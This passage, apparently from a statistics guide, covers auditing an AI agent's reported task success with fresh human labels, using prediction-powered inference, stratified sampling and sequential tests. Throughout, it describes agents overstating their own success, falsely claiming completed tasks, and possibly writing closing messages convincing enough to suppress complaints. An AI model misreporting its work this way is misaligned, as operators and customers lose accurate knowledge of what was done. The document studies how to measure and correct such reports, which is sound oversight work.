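If the old error rates still hold, the correction is slightly more precise than the sample of 225 fresh labels, with a standard error of 2.8 points compared with 3.3. But if the false-claim rate has moved by more than about 2.4 points, the correction is biased enough that the sample gives a smaller squared error on average. The false-claim rate differed by 42 points between airline and telecom tasks.

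### Prediction-powered inference

An operator who has fresh labels can still make use of the unchecked reports. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the average report and corrects it by the average error measured on the checked tasks:

estimate = average report + average of (outcome − report) on the checked tasks.

Suppose the 225 checked tasks include 36 false claims of success and 7 successes that the model didn't claim. The average error is (7 − 36)/225, or −12.9 points, so the estimate is 73% − 12.9 = 60.1%. The margin falls from ±6.4 to ±5.5 points, because the full set of reports shows whether the sample contained too many claims or too few.

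The method does not need accurate reports. In any population, the average report plus the average of outcome minus report equals the average outcome, so bad reports reduce precision but do not cause bias. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss of precision can be large. In its original form, the method is less precise than the labels alone if the reports vary a lot but barely track the outcomes. This happens with the qwen3.7-plus system from the OSWorld runs, for which the original form would need about 44% more labels than simple counting to reach the same precision.

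The usual remedy is to multiply the reports by a weight in both parts of the formula. *Task-Agnostic Machine-Learning-Assisted Inference* (Miao and Lu, 2024) gives the weight that makes the estimate at least as precise as the labels alone in large samples. In the claims example, a weight of about 0.67 reduces the margin from the 225 labels to ±5.1 points, about what 350 labels would give alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls better automatic ratings a "multiplier" on human labels and not a substitute for them, which fits this arithmetic because the method can't work without fresh labels.

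The correction is valid only if the checked tasks come from the same population as the reports. If it uses the 1,000 source tasks instead, it gives the 69% from the earlier comparison of methods, with a margin of ±2.3 points. That interval misses the true rate of 60% because the old sample measures how much the model used to overstate its success. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to labels from a different population under covariate shift, and *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) does so under label shift, but both again require an anchoring assumption.

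Song and colleagues warn of another mistake, which they call double-dipping. If an operator uses the checked tickets to improve the scoring model and then uses the same tickets to measure its errors, the errors look too small and the interval is too narrow.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared correcting success rates using old error rates with correcting them using fresh labels, on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. A judge's error rates depended on features of each run, such as its length, and the agents produced different mixes of runs. The Rogan-Gladen correction used the exact average error rates for the older data, so those rates had no sampling error. It was still off by up to 24.5 points. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 trials. A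 weighted form of prediction-powered inference, using labels from randomly chosen runs of each agent, had a bias below 0.3 points, and its intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time.

Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run helped but took many labels. With 48 kinds of run, raising the number of old labels from 600 to 4,800 cut the average error from 18.8 points to 7.7. Checking a random 12% of the new runs brought it down to about 2 points.

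### Which tasks to check

Instead of drawing all 225 tasks from one pool, the operator can sample claimed successes and admitted failures separately. The estimate then weights the success rate in each group by the group's share of deployment:

θ = 0.73 × (success rate among claims) + 0.27 × (success rate among the rest).

The weights are essential. If an operator checked equal numbers from both groups and simply counted successes, the result would be about 45%. With the right weights, any split gives an unbiased estimate, but some are more precise than others. The best split, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, makes the number of labels in each group proportional to

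share of tasks × √(success rate × failure rate).

For the claims example, with success rates of 78% and 11% in the two groups, the margins are:

| Claimed successes checked | Admitted failures checked | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | ±11.9 points |
| 113 | 112 | ±5.8 points |
| 164 | 61 | ±5.1 points |
| 176 | 49 | ±5.1 points |

The third row follows the groups' shares of deployment, and the fourth is the Neyman split. The two rows are practically equal, so the operator loses almost nothing by using the shares, which are known in advance. The first row shows what an operator might get by concentrating the labelling on tasks that already look bad. That is a sensible way to find failures to repair, but it leaves most of the uncertainty about the success rate in place.

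Choi and colleagues found the same pattern with confidence scores. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. The typical error was 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size, and 2.41 with the ideal split. With equal numbers per group, it was 4.56, worse than the roughly 2.8 points expected from ignoring confidence. Most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so the equal split put too many labels in the small ones.

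Checking fewer tasks where the model is nearly certain can make the estimate worse. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on 19 question-answering systems, using an automatic rater's scores to predict where human verdicts would vary. The rule reduced the squared error for 13 systems, in one case by half, but raised it by 72% for another. The rater had assigned near-certainty to that system's top-scoring answers, so the rule gave them 5 labels instead of 25, although people rejected 23% of those answers. The same mistake is likely with agents that are overconfident about their failures. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with labels in proportion to group size.

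After such grouping, prediction-powered inference adds little, because the two approaches draw on the same information. With ten groups, even the ideal linear correction lowered the squared error by only 1% to 5%. The correction is more useful with coarser groups or none, and it can be combined with grouping. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combined the two for summaries of documents, and got about as much precision from 300 human ratings as from 600 human ratings without either method.

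Using fresh labels to estimate a judge's error rates is rarely better than using them to check the model's answers directly. In Choi and colleagues' tests, estimating the judge's error rates would have needed fewer labels than direct checking for only 6 of 56 pairs of model and judge on MMLU-Pro, and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking because it accepted too many wrong answers.

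### When every group needs its own guarantee

A sample of 225 labels gives only an overall success rate. An operator with ten customers who wants ±6.4 points for each needs 225 labels per customer, or about 460 per customer for 95% confidence that all ten intervals are right. Estimating the success rate at a single confidence level also takes more labels. For the three-level model, 225 random labels would include about 90 highly rated tasks. If 75% of those succeeded, the margin would be ±9 points, which would rule out the 62% from capped scaling of success but not the 83% from capped scaling of failure.

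Han and colleagues proved that without fresh labels, a classifier's sets of plausible answers cannot be both reliable and usefully small under every shift. They also worked out how many labels are needed. They collect labelled deployment examples of each class and use them to set a cutoff on the scores, so that the set includes the right answer at least 90% of the time.

The safest finite cutoff is the most extreme score in the sample. It is too strict only if all m examples happen to fall within the easiest 90%, which has a probability of 0.9^m. To be 95% confident about all K classes together, the method requires

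0.9^m ≤ 0.05 / (2K).

With 60 classes, that means 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. With two classes, it would be 42 per class. If a class has fewer labels than the minimum, the method has to include it in every set, which is safe but uninformative. The sets are still large just above the minimum. In a test on recognising human actions, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration with the same labels, though ordinary calibration lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

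Bringing every cutoff within ε of its ideal value requires a number of labels per class proportional to (log K)/ε². Han and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their result concerns prediction sets. Estimating a single success rate takes fewer labels because it is only one number.

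### Checking a proposed correction as outcomes arrive

Sometimes an operator has already chosen a correction and wants to know whether the first few outcomes support it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* describes a test for this. It starts a running total at 1. After each checked task, it multiplies the total by

(probability of this outcome under the corrected score) / (probability under the old score).

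For the three-level model, the proposed correction lowers a high rating from 92% to 75%. Each success on a task with that rating multiplies the total by 0.81, and each failure multiplies it by 3.25. If the total exceeds 20, the test confirms the correction. If the old scores are right, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the operator checks it and whenever they stop.

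If the corrected scores in this example are right, the test would confirm them after only about 17 checked tasks on average, according to the paper's formula. But confirmation only means that the corrected scores predict better than the old ones. In the case where the model overlooked three eighths of its failures, the correction gave a success rate of 50% when the true rate was 20%. The test would still confirm that correction after only about five tasks, because the old scores were even further off.

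The error guarantee also requires that the old scores were calibrated and that the operator fixed the correction before seeing the outcomes. In the paper's simulations, which used numerical predictions, false confirmations rose from 3% to 36% when the true variance was twice the model's stated variance.

An operator who repeatedly checks the success rate itself during an audit needs a different kind of interval. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits of up to 3,000 runs and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. A *confidence sequence*, which is wider but allows for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. This method assumes that the agent stays the same and that the tasks are independent. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, also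 use unlabelled data to reach a verdict sooner, but their test of a success rate relies on label shift.

### Complaints, refunds and late outcomes

Many operators learn some outcomes without asking, because customers complain, request refunds or reopen tickets. If 800 of the 10,000 tasks lead to a justified complaint, the success rate is at most 92%. This limit needs no assumption about the model, but it does not help choose between 60% and 72.8%.

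The operator also cannot treat the complaints as a sample. Song and colleagues found that when the outcome affects whether anyone records it, every method they tried was biased, including using the labels alone. The reweighting that Ulichney and Coston use for selectively checked tasks does not help either, because it requires that recorded features explain which outcomes come to light. Every complaint is about a failed task, whether the ticket is long or short, so reweighting by ticket length cannot show how many tasks succeeded.

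A random sample can make complaints more informative. Suppose 90 of the 225 checked tasks failed, and 18 of those 90 had led to a complaint. Then about one failure in five produces a complaint, so the operator can estimate 4,000 failures from 800 complaints. This adds nothing for the current month, since the sample already gives the failure rate more precisely. In later months, the operator could use the complaint count to estimate the success rate, but only by assuming that customers still complain about the same share of failures. That share may well fall if the agent's closing messages become more convincing.

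Late outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose a bug fix counts as a success if nobody reopens the ticket within 30 days. After ten days, the only tasks with a known outcome are failures. If the operator waits until the 30 days have passed for every task in a batch, the outcomes will be complete, but by then they will be source data for a newer batch.

A random sample becomes selective if some of its tasks can't be checked. If the operator can check only 200 of the 225 and finds 120 successes, the success rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 53% to 64%, before allowing for sampling error. Replacing the uncheckable tasks with ones that are easier to check would hide this uncertainty without reducing it.
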